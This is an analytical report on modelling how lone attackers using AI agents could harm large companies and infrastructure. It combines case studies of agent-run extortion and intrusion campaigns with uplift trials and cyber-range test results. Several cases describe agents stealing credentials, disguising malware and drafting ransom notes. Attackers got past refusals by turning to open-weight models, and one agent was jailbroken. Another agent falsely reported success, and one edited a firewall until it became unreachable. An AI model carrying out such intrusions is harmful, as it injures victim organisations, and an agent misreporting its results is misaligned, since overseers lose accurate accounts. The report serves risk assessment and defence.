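# Modelling how individual attackers with AI could threaten large companies and critical infrastructure

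## How a small attack can become a large one

An AI model that can find and fix flaws in software can also help someone break into a computer. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test their models for this ability, and researchers have begun to estimate how much harm it could do. Much of the worry is that one person or a small group, who today can cause trouble for a household or a small firm, might use good AI tools to extort a large company, interrupt a water or power supply, or release software that spreads by itself across a country.

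Nobody knows precisely how much cybercrime costs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures can both be right, because the larger one includes what organisations spend on defence and the smaller one covers only what victims reported. Anyone who estimates the extra harm from AI is therefore adding to a total that is uncertain by a factor of ten.

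### Extortion, stolen access and control systems

Ransomware is malicious software (malware) that encrypts the files on a device, making them and the systems that rely on them unusable. The attacker then demands money to decrypt the files. According to the *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, attackers have since added a second threat: they copy the victim's data and threaten to release it. Using both threats together is called double extortion. Some attackers skip the encryption and only threaten to release the data, and backups do not protect a victim against that. More than 120 ransomware brands were active during 2025, according to the journal eucrim's summary of a 2026 assessment by Europol, the EU police agency.

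The person who breaks into a network may not be the one who extorts the victim. Help Net Security reports that initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others, including ransomware gangs. Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025) lists mostly simple methods of breaking in: exploiting known flaws that the victim has not patched, exploiting badly configured services, and using stolen passwords. Once brokers have a lasting foothold, they advertise it on criminal platforms.

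The attacks described so far involve office computers, which hold email, invoices and customer records. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as a water company's pumps and valves or a power grid's breakers. An intruder who reaches those computers can stop or damage the equipment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models attacks on infrastructure as starting in the office network and moving from there to the control systems. An attack that never reaches the control systems can still hurt the public. CISA warns that ransomware and data theft can leave an organisation without the data it needs to deliver critical services.

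### A scale from hobbyists to states

How far an attacker gets depends largely on people, time and money. RAND, a US research organisation, sorted attacks by these resources into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It built the scale to work out how well AI companies must guard their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft (RAND, 2024). The table condenses the definitions that *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

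| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professionals; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
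| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

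An operation belongs to a level if it is roughly comparable to, or weaker than, what the people specified for that level could do with the specified time and money. The levels are cumulative, so a state that can run an OC5 operation can also run all the lesser ones. RAND treats the levels as marks along a continuum. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

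RAND places even a lone insider, such as a disgruntled employee, in OC3, because a robust defence against insiders takes about as much investment as a defence against a criminal syndicate. Since the definitions are based on comparable capability, one person whose AI tools did the work of ten professionals would arguably also count as OC3, even with an OC1 budget.

Later papers adapt RAND's scale. Murray and colleagues keep its labels but apply them to attackers, so their OC3 actor can run OC3 operations at most. Halstead and Righetti also rank actors, as TA1 to TA5, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They leave insiders out of the third level and count a whole state as one actor. Their small survey suggests there are about a million actors at the lowest level and about five at the highest. Anterola and colleagues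 use AT1 to AT5 for people who turn AI against third parties, whereas RAND had thieves of model weights in mind. They also changed the assumptions about resources and skill, and they warn that their tiers are not equivalent to RAND's, so an estimate for AT3 cannot simply be used for OC3. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) departs further from the scale and sets out six attributes for describing an attacker.

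### Five routes to large harm

An attacker near the bottom of the scale can still cause as much harm as one would expect from an attacker at the top. This can happen in five main ways, and AI could make each of them more likely.

The simplest way for a small attack to become a large one is to reach more victims. If AI cuts the work of a break-in from a week to a day, the same person can try several times as many organisations in a year, and people who could never have managed one attempt may join in. No single victim suffers more than before. Murray and colleagues call an increase in the number of attacks volume uplift. Uplift in general is the change that AI causes in attackers' numbers, speed, success or damage. It is measured against a baseline, which is the estimated risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI.

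AI might also let attackers reach better-defended victims, an effect called target uplift. A large company has more to lose than a small one and can pay a larger ransom, but it can also afford better security. To look for this effect, Murray and colleagues pair some of their scenarios so that the same class of attacker targets a small company in one and a large company in the other. However, they left out combinations they judged unrealistic, such as a hobbyist attacking critical infrastructure, so their scenarios exclude the largest jump in target by assumption.

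An attacker who breaks into a large network but doesn't know how to extort its owner can also sell access to a stronger group. A criminal group with ten professionals and a million dollars can then continue the attack. The seller's skill no longer limits the damage, so AI can contribute to a large attack even if it helps only with the break-in.

Malware that spreads by itself removes a different limit, the attacker's time. A worm, as Halstead and Righetti define it, passes from one computer system to another without the attacker breaking into each one. Some worms need a person to open an attachment, while others need no action from the victim. A worm's makers may not be able to contain it. NotPetya, a 2017 worm aimed at Ukraine, did severe damage around the world.

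The fifth route is through a victim that many others depend on. Suppose one company, perhaps not a very large one, processes card payments for 5,000 pharmacies. If an intruder encrypts its servers, none of those pharmacies can take a card, even though the malware does not spread beyond the company. The attack may be ordinary, and the attacker may not know about the pharmacies.

Real cases can combine these. For example, a broker might sell access to such a payment company to a group that could not have broken in alone.

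### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

To compare routes as different as these, researchers need a common measure. Murray and colleagues use expected harm, the average yearly damage that a model predicts, and they build it from four factors:

**expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The baseline is therefore 10,000 attempts, 100 successes and $100 million of damage a year. If AI doubles the attempts to 20 per attacker and raises the success rate to 1.5%, there are 300 successes in 20,000 attempts, and expected harm rises by $200 million to $300 million. Doubling the attempts alone would have added $100 million, and the higher success rate alone would have added $50 million. The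 remaining $50 million arises because the higher success rate also applies to the extra attempts. Studying each effect of AI separately and adding up the results is therefore a mistake.

Anterola and colleagues use a shorter version that combines attackers and attempts into one volume of attacks (10,000 and then 20,000 in the example). For each type of attack, they calculate the harm with AI and subtract the baseline, then add up the results. In their main calculations, AI changes the volume and the chance of success, while damage per success stays fixed. This is a serious limitation here, because better-defended victims, worms and widely used suppliers affect the total harm mainly through damage per success. If ten of the 300 successful attacks in the example hit large companies and did $50 million of damage each, the total would rise from $300 million to $790 million, even though the other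 290 victims were the same small firms as before.

An attack's chance of success depends on its attack chain, the ordered steps that must all succeed for the attack to reach its goal. An attacker might need to get in, gain wider permissions, move to other machines, copy the data and encrypt the files. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones worked. Five steps at 40% each give about 1%. If AI raises one of them to 60%, the result is about 1.5%, so help with a single step can account for the whole improvement in the invented case.

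An attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. An attacker with a 20% chance of deceiving an employee and an independent 25% chance of finding an unpatched flaw fails at both 60% of the time (0.8 × 0.75), and so gets in 40% of the time. An attacker who buys working access from a broker skips that step, and has about a 2.6% chance of completing the remaining four steps at 40% each.

The steps in a chain are rarely equally hard. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 1.5% of the time, the whole chain again succeeds about 1% of the time. Help that made all four easy steps certain to succeed would raise that only to 1.5%, while help that brought the hard step to 50% would raise it to about 33%. An estimate of uplift therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the bottleneck step.

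The multiplication simplifies real attacks. Murray and colleagues count each step only as a success or a failure. Anterola and colleagues ignore correlation between stages, although a company that is careless about passwords is probably careless about other things. Both groups measure harm in dollars. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that an attack on infrastructure may kill people, but leave deaths out for simplicity.

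### Why a test score is not enough

Halstead and Righetti define a risk model as a structured account of how a capability leads to harm, with estimates of how likely and how severe that harm would be. Security teams usually mean something narrower by a threat model: the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target, such as a water company. An AI developer's users might attack anybody, so the developer has to consider whole populations of attackers and victims, and it needs numbers to do so. The terms are used loosely, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, also calls the developer's task threat modelling.

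Suppose a new model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises and its predecessor solved 20%. The effect on harm depends on which steps of an attack the exercises cover. Harm could rise many times over if they cover the bottleneck, but would change very little if they cover steps that attackers already manage nine times in ten. The score also doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model, whether safeguards would stop them, or how much a successful attack would harm the victim. A low score is hard to interpret for the same reasons, since the exercises may have missed the bottleneck. Developers still mostly tie their safeguards to capability thresholds because, as the Frontier Model Forum observes, capabilities are easier to measure than risk.

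Even a good estimate of expected harm should separate the harm from many small attacks from the harm from rare large ones. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat help that adds up across many novices compared with help that lets one actor carry out a single huge attack. In the invented case, AI added $200 million a year in harm through thousands of extra small attacks. A different model might add no small attacks but create a 2% chance each year of a worm that does $10 billion of damage, which is also an expected $200 million a year. In most years there would be no worm, so a developer that waited for losses to show up in the statistics would see nothing wrong. Watching for accounts that attack many small firms might reduce the first harm, but it would do little about a worm that someone needs to release only once.

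## One person extorting seventeen organisations

An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a task itself, running commands and reading the results. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations, copy their data and extort them. According to the report, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and a defence contractor. The attacker threatened to release the data, rather than encrypting it, and demanded from $75,000 to, occasionally, more than $500,000.

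The agent helped at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, and the attacker chose victims from the results. During the break-ins, it collected passwords, helped the attacker reach more machines and disguised malware to evade security software. Afterwards, it sorted the stolen files, used each victim's finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted a ransom note with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. It also listed other ways to make money from the data, such as selling it or blackmailing the people named in it.

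Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI can have the impact of an entire criminal team. A rough comparison supports this. Digital IT News' *Securin 2025 Ransomware Report* says that Securin, a security company, counted 7,061 confirmed ransomware victims and 117 groups, or about 60 victims per group. If those victims fell within one year, the average group had about five a month, and this operator's 17 in a month would be more than three times that. However, the 17 were only "potentially affected", which is a looser standard than "confirmed", and nobody knows whether the operator could have kept up that pace.

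### The four factors in this case

This case involved one attacker, but a risk model also needs an estimate of how many other people could do the same, which depends on how much this attacker already knew. Anthropic's descriptions give mixed evidence. In the summary of its report, Anthropic warns that people with few technical skills have used AI for work that once took years of training, but its example is writing ransomware, which this attacker didn't do. It says only that the attacks in this campaign would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to carry out by hand. The attacker also gave the agent a file of preferred methods. Anthropic's reconstruction of that file includes several ways to steal credentials and a seven-step checklist for each new network. A complete novice probably wouldn't have known to ask for these, unless they had also used an AI model to help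 write the file.

If a hobbyist could run this campaign, around a million people could imitate it, going by Halstead and Righetti's small survey. If it took an experienced criminal, AI mostly saved that person time, and far fewer people could do the same. The file makes an experienced criminal somewhat more likely, but it's weak evidence.

Attempts are harder to count. Scanning thousands of access points is more like searching for a way in than making thousands of attempts to break in. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations the attacker tried and failed to enter. There were probably some, since an illustrative session summary in its report lists abandoned targets.

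We can't calculate the success rate without knowing the number of serious attempts. The 17 victims could have come from 170 attempts at a 10% success rate or from 1,700 at 1%. The harm already done is the same in both cases, but the developer's response should depend on the rate. At 10%, the model may be good at breaking in, and the developer should worry about its skill. At 1%, the attacker may have relied on the agent's speed, and limits on automated activity might help more.

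There is also no estimate of how many organisations the same person could have extorted in a month without AI. AI added twelve victims if that number is five, but only two if it is fifteen.

The report gives the ransom demands but not what victims paid. If all 17 organisations received one demand between $75,000 and $500,000, the attacker asked for somewhere between $1.3 million and $8.5 million in total. The attacker probably received much less. TelcoNews UK reported in February 2026 that, according to the security company Arctic Wolf, most firms hit by ransomware now refuse to pay. If four of the 17 had paid $150,000 each, the attacker would have made $600,000, but all 17 would have had to investigate the break-in, and those that lost medical or personal records might have had to notify thousands of people. Payments therefore understate the harm, but they are still worth knowing because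 they affect whether the attacker carries on and whether others copy the method.

### Campaigns with better records

A campaign that began on 25 September 2026 fills one of these gaps. A single Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack the websites of companies in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, with instructions of fewer than 100 characters each. Albeu's *AI agents attacked more than 1,200 websites with just a few instructions* reports the findings of Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites, and successful attacks took about 23 hours on average. Newsbomb's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις με AI* reports that more than 100 attempts succeeded. Fagerland estimates that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI, which is within the budget for OC2, the second-lowest level on RAND's scale.

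That is a success rate of about 8%, at about $4 per attempt and $50 per success. But success here means getting into a website, which is only the first step towards extortion. The targets included the farm machinery maker Deere and the home appliance maker SharkNinja. Deere found no evidence that the intruder had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters could not establish whether the hacker had stolen any data. Using 8% in the expected-harm formula as the chance of extorting a large company would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

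Several AI-assisted attackers have struggled with the last step, getting paid. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who breached nine Mexican government agencies and another, in Ethiopia, who hacked at least 14 companies. Both had trouble turning their access into cash. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack by an AI agent, which it named JadePuffer. The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent never saved the decryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

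If getting paid is the bottleneck, better AI help with break-ins will raise extortion income by less than it raises the number of break-ins. An attacker can get around that bottleneck by working with an established gang. In a ransomware-as-a-service operation, the gang supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of one such gang who used Claude Code in six intrusions in late June 2026. At one victim, the affiliate asked the agent which databases mattered most, and it ranked them. At an Australian energy utility, the agent edited a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable. Mistakes like that could alert the defenders or cause an unintended outage.

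### Twelve agents and one operator

On 4 November 2026 Acronis, a cybersecurity company, published an investigation of one operator who had used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports hundreds of targets, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and some carried out attacks. The agents did not communicate with each other, so the operator had to coordinate them. The operator did this through ordinary messaging apps and reused written instructions across campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026).

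Acronis confirmed some breaches. The intruder took medical data from a patient-care system at Taipei's fire department and collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico. In Thailand the agents found 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of them, so they succeeded at no more than 7% of the universities. Both this figure and the 8% in the website campaign are too rough for their similarity to mean much.

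The operator reached far more organisations than the extortionist Anthropic described, but the known damage is harder to estimate in money. Cybernews mentions no ransom demands, and Acronis could not tell what the operator wanted beyond compromising as many organisations as possible. The damage can't be estimated from the number of agents either. In a case investigated by the security company TrendAI, 44 agents checked at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

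The operator's skill is clearer here than in Anthropic's case. Acronis's researchers said the operator had built the kind of system many professionals try to build in their day jobs. In Acronis (2026), the company's research lead Santiago Pontiroli describes the year's main trend as AI helping "capable operators" coordinate more of an attack. So this case is evidence that AI lets one skilled person work on the scale of a team, but it is hardly evidence about beginners.

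Safeguards also had some effect in this case. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities. The operator turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. These were less effective and made many mistakes. The refusals therefore probably lowered the chance of success per attempt, though nobody measured by how much. This effect would shrink as open-weight models improve.

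### A person setting goals for a model

Bitdefender, another security company, investigated an attack on a group of UK schools between 10 and 19 September 2026. The attacker was an affiliate of a ransomware operation called 3AM, and encrypted 37 of the 50 machines that the intrusion reached. Bitdefender thinks a person and a model shared the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine. When a command failed, a new version usually followed within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was small or a complete rewrite. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose each goal and a model handled the retries.

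This is an inference from timing, since Bitdefender did not have the attacker's conversations with a model. The timing also allows a rough guess at how much time the model saved. Commands that looked like a person's came two to 16 minutes apart, while the nine retries that Bitdefender timed came about a minute apart. If a person had written those retries at the slower pace, they would have taken between ten minutes and a little over two hours longer, in an attack that lasted nine days. The model may have saved more time elsewhere, for example on the final day, when the attacker linked three separate school networks in about three hours.

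Bitdefender also judged that the attackers already had the skill and money the attack needed. In the formula's terms, AI may have let them attempt more attacks per year, but there is no sign that it brought in a new attacker or let them breach a better-defended victim. Bitdefender expects such attacks to become more common in 2027 because they make economic sense. That is plausible even if AI saves only a few hours per attack, since a gang can repeat the saving at every victim.

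### Which accounts are the most dangerous

A developer can't investigate every suspicious user as thoroughly as Anthropic investigated the extortionist, so it needs signs that separate dangerous accounts from the rest. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for such signs in 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, producing 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the threat from the user, including intent and technical skill, up to 35 for how far the model could help with the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

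The strongest sign of a high score was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used the model for this, and they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Many more accounts (67%) used the model to write malware. Guru and colleagues found that the most widespread techniques were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk users.

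A user's skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), and the number of techniques they used correlated only weakly with the score (0.27). Each accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to an espionage campaign that used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts. Its operators stood out because they had connected the steps of the attack so that the agent could go from one to the next without waiting for instructions.

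These results are useful, but "predict" is too strong a word for them. The score is Anthropic's own estimate of risk, and Claude graded the users' technical skill. Guru and colleagues did not test whether accounts with high scores went on to cause more damage. Part of the score is for impact, and someone already moving around a victim's network tends to score highly on that part, so some of the link with lateral movement may come from how the score is calculated. Lateral movement is also a late sign, because by the time a user asks for help with it, the intruder is already inside the network.

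The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. They also report more users of low or moderate skill asking for help with live intrusions, rather than only with preparation. This is the best evidence so far that AI might be increasing the number of capable attackers. It would be stronger if they had included every banned account, not just those with enough detail to analyse.

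### Extortion was rising anyway

Extortion cases have increased, as we would expect if AI were already giving many lone attackers the reach of a team, but the rise was under way well before AI agents could help with an intrusion. Charl van der Walt heads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, the security division of the French telecoms group Orange. He told the Financial Times that his team had counted about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114. He attributed the increase to more digital business, more professional criminals and cryptocurrencies that made payment easier.

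From 2020 to 2025 the count grew by an average of about 36% a year. In the first nine months of 2026 Orange counted 7,500 incidents, a pace of 10,000 a year, which is about 41% more than in 2025. That is slightly above the average but hardly a break in the trend. In December 2025 City AM's *Cyberattacks decaying Western economies, expert warns* had already reported a jump of 44.5% over 11 months. It also cites Orange as saying that the number of victims had tripled since 2020, while the later figures imply nearly a fivefold rise. Orange may have changed its coverage or its definitions, so small differences in growth are weak evidence of a real change.

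An extortionist who kept up 17 victims a month would have 204 in a year, and 35 such people would account for all 7,100 incidents that Orange counted in 2025. So there can't have been many extortionists like the one Anthropic described that year, unless most of their victims were missing from Orange's count. That is possible, because a lone extortionist who threatens a company privately and gets paid may leave no public trace.

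Van der Walt also said that none of the incidents was an automated attack led by AI, although some may have involved some use of AI tools. This is consistent with the cases above, because a person directed the extortion of the 17 organisations, the 12 agents and the attack on the schools. His statement leaves open how many of the 7,500 incidents AI made faster or cheaper to carry out.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, told the Financial Times that ordinary criminals mostly use AI for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up their passwords. They might be slow to change, because they have no reason to spend time and money on unknown software flaws if phishing gets them in for free. His argument is convincing for unknown flaws but weaker for agents that cost $4 per attempt. Nicholas Butts of Microsoft told NDTV that attackers still get in through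 weaknesses that have existed for years, then use AI to work faster once inside. If he is right, AI may be affecting the later steps of an attack more than the first.

### Attackers who get caught

AI developers, security companies and criminals each see or publish only some attacks, which distorts the evidence in different directions. Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. The operator Acronis described switched to locally run models for attacks, which no developer could see. If skilled attackers are more likely than beginners to leave, Anthropic's data will understate the skill of people who use AI for crime.

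Security companies often find a case because the attacker was careless. Acronis found a misconfigured server holding more than 90,000 files. ČT24's *Ruští vyděrači obelhali agenta AI. Ten pro ně napadl několik firem* reports that an extortion group accidentally exposed a server, which let Gambit Security learn how the group had used an AI agent against at least seven firms. Malbear Labs found an unprotected directory containing more than 70 transcripts of an agent's attack on a European telecoms provider. Operators who secure their servers are missing from this sample, and they may well be more capable.

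Exposed logs are useful because they include failures, but the agent wrote much of their content. In the telecoms case, the agent reported reaching what Malbear described as millions of patient records. In the account reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, Malbear does not say whether anyone checked this with a victim. If an agent wrongly reports success, a risk model based on its logs would overstate both the success rate and the damage.

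Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and dramatic cases get more attention, so first accounts of autonomy deserve some skepticism. Early reports presented JadePuffer as fully autonomous. Sysdig later clarified that a human operator had been involved, according to UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*.

Incident counts can be too high or too low. Bitdefender (2026) draws partly on leak sites, where gangs post details of their victims, and it found that one apparently fast-growing new group was a hoax. Posts on Bitdefender's *Business Insights* (2026) blog report that different gangs increasingly list the same victim, which inflates the totals. Secrecy has the opposite effect, and the posts report that more than half of the security and IT professionals who had experienced a breach in the past year said they had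 been told to keep it confidential, even when it was reportable.

An AI developer could use data it already holds to publish how many organisations each banned user tried to enter, how many attempts failed and at which step. These figures would supply the success rate missing from the case of the 17 organisations, but they would not reveal payments or what the same people could have done without AI.

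## Tests of whether AI helps complete a whole attack

A randomised trial compares people who are given AI with people who aren't, so it can show what attackers would manage without AI, which records of real attacks can't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to run such a trial, which found little clear benefit from AI. AISI also runs its own tests, in which an AI agent attacks a simulated company network without human help. The newest agents succeed in every run they complete.

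### People with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 157 people, half with AI tools and half without, that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws, and included three attack chains to complete from start to finish. The AI group used leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

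AI's effect on whether participants completed a whole chain was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points and the share of technical participants by 5. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed could also be due to chance.

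Another weakness of the speed ratios is that they compare only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, they would have lowered the AI group's average speed, and the ratio of 2.2 would understate how much AI sped up any one person.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people enough basic skill and motivation to carry on. In a risk model, this would mostly increase the number of people who try an attack and how often they try. It would raise their chance of success less if the bottleneck comes later in the chain, but an attacker who gets stuck partway can still sell any access they have gained.

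Safeguards also made the people with AI less efficient. Half of them had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. But a criminal with several weeks to spare might care less about the lost time than someone in a trial.

### What 157 people can show

AI could have a real effect even if a trial's result is statistically insignificant, because the trial may be too small to detect it. Suppose half of the participants were novices, so that about 40 had AI and 40 did not. If 12 of the 40 without AI finished the easiest chain, and 19 of the 40 with AI did, the gain would be about 18 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 39. A trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain were about 30 points. Even with all 157 people in one comparison, the true gain would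 have to be about 21 points.

The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants is even less certain. With 40 people in each of four groups, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way. It is reasonable to think that AI helps beginners more, since other research has found the same, but this trial is weak evidence for it.

If nobody in a group of 78 finishes one of the harder chains, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Among Halstead and Righetti's million or so lowest-level attackers, 4% would be 40,000 people. If AI tripled the success rate on a hard chain from 1% to 3%, expected harm would triple if nothing else changed, but a trial would need about 760 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. RAND's trial could therefore have detected AI turning most novices into competent attackers, but it could easily have missed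 AI making a small number of them dangerous.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code with two models available in April 2026, Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in less than an hour, for less than $20 in total, while people in the original trial had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

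The challenges were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the different results. But two other things changed at once: the models were newer, and they ran as agents rather than chatbots. An agent runs the commands, reads the output and decides what to do next by itself. With a chatbot, the user has to do all of this, and a novice can go wrong at any step.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled in the eight months between August 2025, the date of the trial's best models, and April 2026. Such an improvement would matter a lot, but nobody has tested how much of RAND's result came from better models and how much from removing the novice.

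Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That's probably true, but they didn't repeat the trial with novices, and some people may find the installation difficult. Nobody was trying to stop the attacks, either. In one case, a model saved time by using what a different model had left behind on the target, which would inflate a test score if the researchers didn't reset the target. It also suggests that a company that doesn't fully clean up after one intrusion may be easier to attack the next time.

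### Agents alone in a simulated company

AISI's tests use simulated networks called cyber ranges, and are longer and more complicated than RAND's challenges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing passwords and moving between machines. The agent begins with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

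The *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Agents lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. These figures imply that the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps.

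In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 runs, which is why sources give different figures for the model. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic gave the stronger version to the organisations in Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs in its first test, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10.

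A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an agent completes an attack this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the agent's success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the share of runs it finishes, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the actual gain may have come from one or two of them.

Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, a form of operational technology. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as seven steps long. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial controls. The newer version was the first model to finish the range, completing 3 of 10 runs. It succeeded half as often as on The Last Ones even though Cooling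 Tower has less than a quarter as many steps, so counting steps is a poor way to compare how hard two attacks are.

By July, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both came close to completing the simulation. Open-weight models were well behind. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November 2025, which had never completed the simulation.

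### How much ten runs can tell

Six successes in ten runs give an observed rate of 60%, but the true rate could be very different. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others, then:

**chance of exactly k successes in 10 runs = C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ**

Here C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed, which is 210 when *k* is 6. Even if *p* is 60%, the agent gets exactly six successes only about a quarter of the time. The 95% confidence interval excludes values of *p* that would make the observed result very unlikely. If *p* were 26%, six or more successes would happen only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, six or fewer would be equally rare. The interval therefore runs from 26% to 88%, and expected harm is more than three times as high at the top as at the bottom.

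The table applies the same method to the other results, including those for Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI reported on in December.

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Completed runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | April | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
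| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
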